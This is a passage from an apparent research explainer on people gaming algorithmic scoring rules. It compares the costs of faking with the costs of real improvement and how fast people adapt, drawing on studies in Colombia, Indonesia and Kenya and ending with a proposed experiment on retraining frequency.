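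Rough estimates may be possible without a large experiment. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. The answers implied that the cost of sending extra texts was about 100 times what the experiment had measured, and the cost of making extra calls about 11 times. Even so, their model predicted that a robust income rule based on these answers would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs. For a rule that predicted intelligence, using the survey answers brought no improvement.

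### Costs and speeds outside the models

In the lending model of Couto and colleagues, faking and improving each have a single fixed cost, and faking always costs less than improving. In the Kenyan estimates, the cost of faking depends on what the bank measures. Participants in Kenya also faked more when they were paid more, whereas an applicant in the model either fakes completely or not at all.

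Banks may therefore be able to avoid the trap in that model by scoring only features that are harder to fake than to improve. Bad applicants would then improve, the Medium threshold would be best for everyone, and faster retraining would no longer lead banks to lend to fakers. But it is difficult to find features that are both hard to fake and good at predicting repayment.

AI tools that produced convincing false payslips would have the opposite effect. They would change little in the original lending model, where Medium banks already accept every faker, but more in the version where banks catch every faker.

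None of these studies measured how hard it is to improve. The Kenyan participants could send fewer texts, but this didn't make them earn more. In Indonesia, people were more willing to deny owning a television than to go without one, which fits the idea that lying is easier than real change. But going without a television doesn't make a household poorer, so it doesn't change what the census was meant to measure either.

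The studies give only rough information about speed.

| | How soon people responded | How often the rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Within about 17 months of the formula's release, with the effect still growing years later | Once, about six years after the release |
| Indonesia | Within about six months, with no effect visible a year later | New census every three to four years |
| Kenya | Within a week | Weekly, as part of the experiment |

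The Colombian officials and the government look much closer in speed if we count the years during which the manipulation kept growing, not just the officials' first visible response. Comparing that first response with the government's complete redesign would suggest that officials adapted about four times as fast, or r = 0.25.

A single rate also describes some kinds of adaptation badly. Björkegren and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a digital lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The lender would have needed to respond within hours to stop him that day, but changing its model every month might have made much of his earlier testing useless.

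None of these studies varied how often the decision-maker updated its rule, so they can't show whether faster updating helps or hurts. Researchers could adapt the Kenyan app to test this by dividing participants into groups, retraining one group's rule every week and another's every two months, and comparing the errors over a year. Each rule would have to be trained only on its own group's data and stay in place long enough for participants to learn how to game it.
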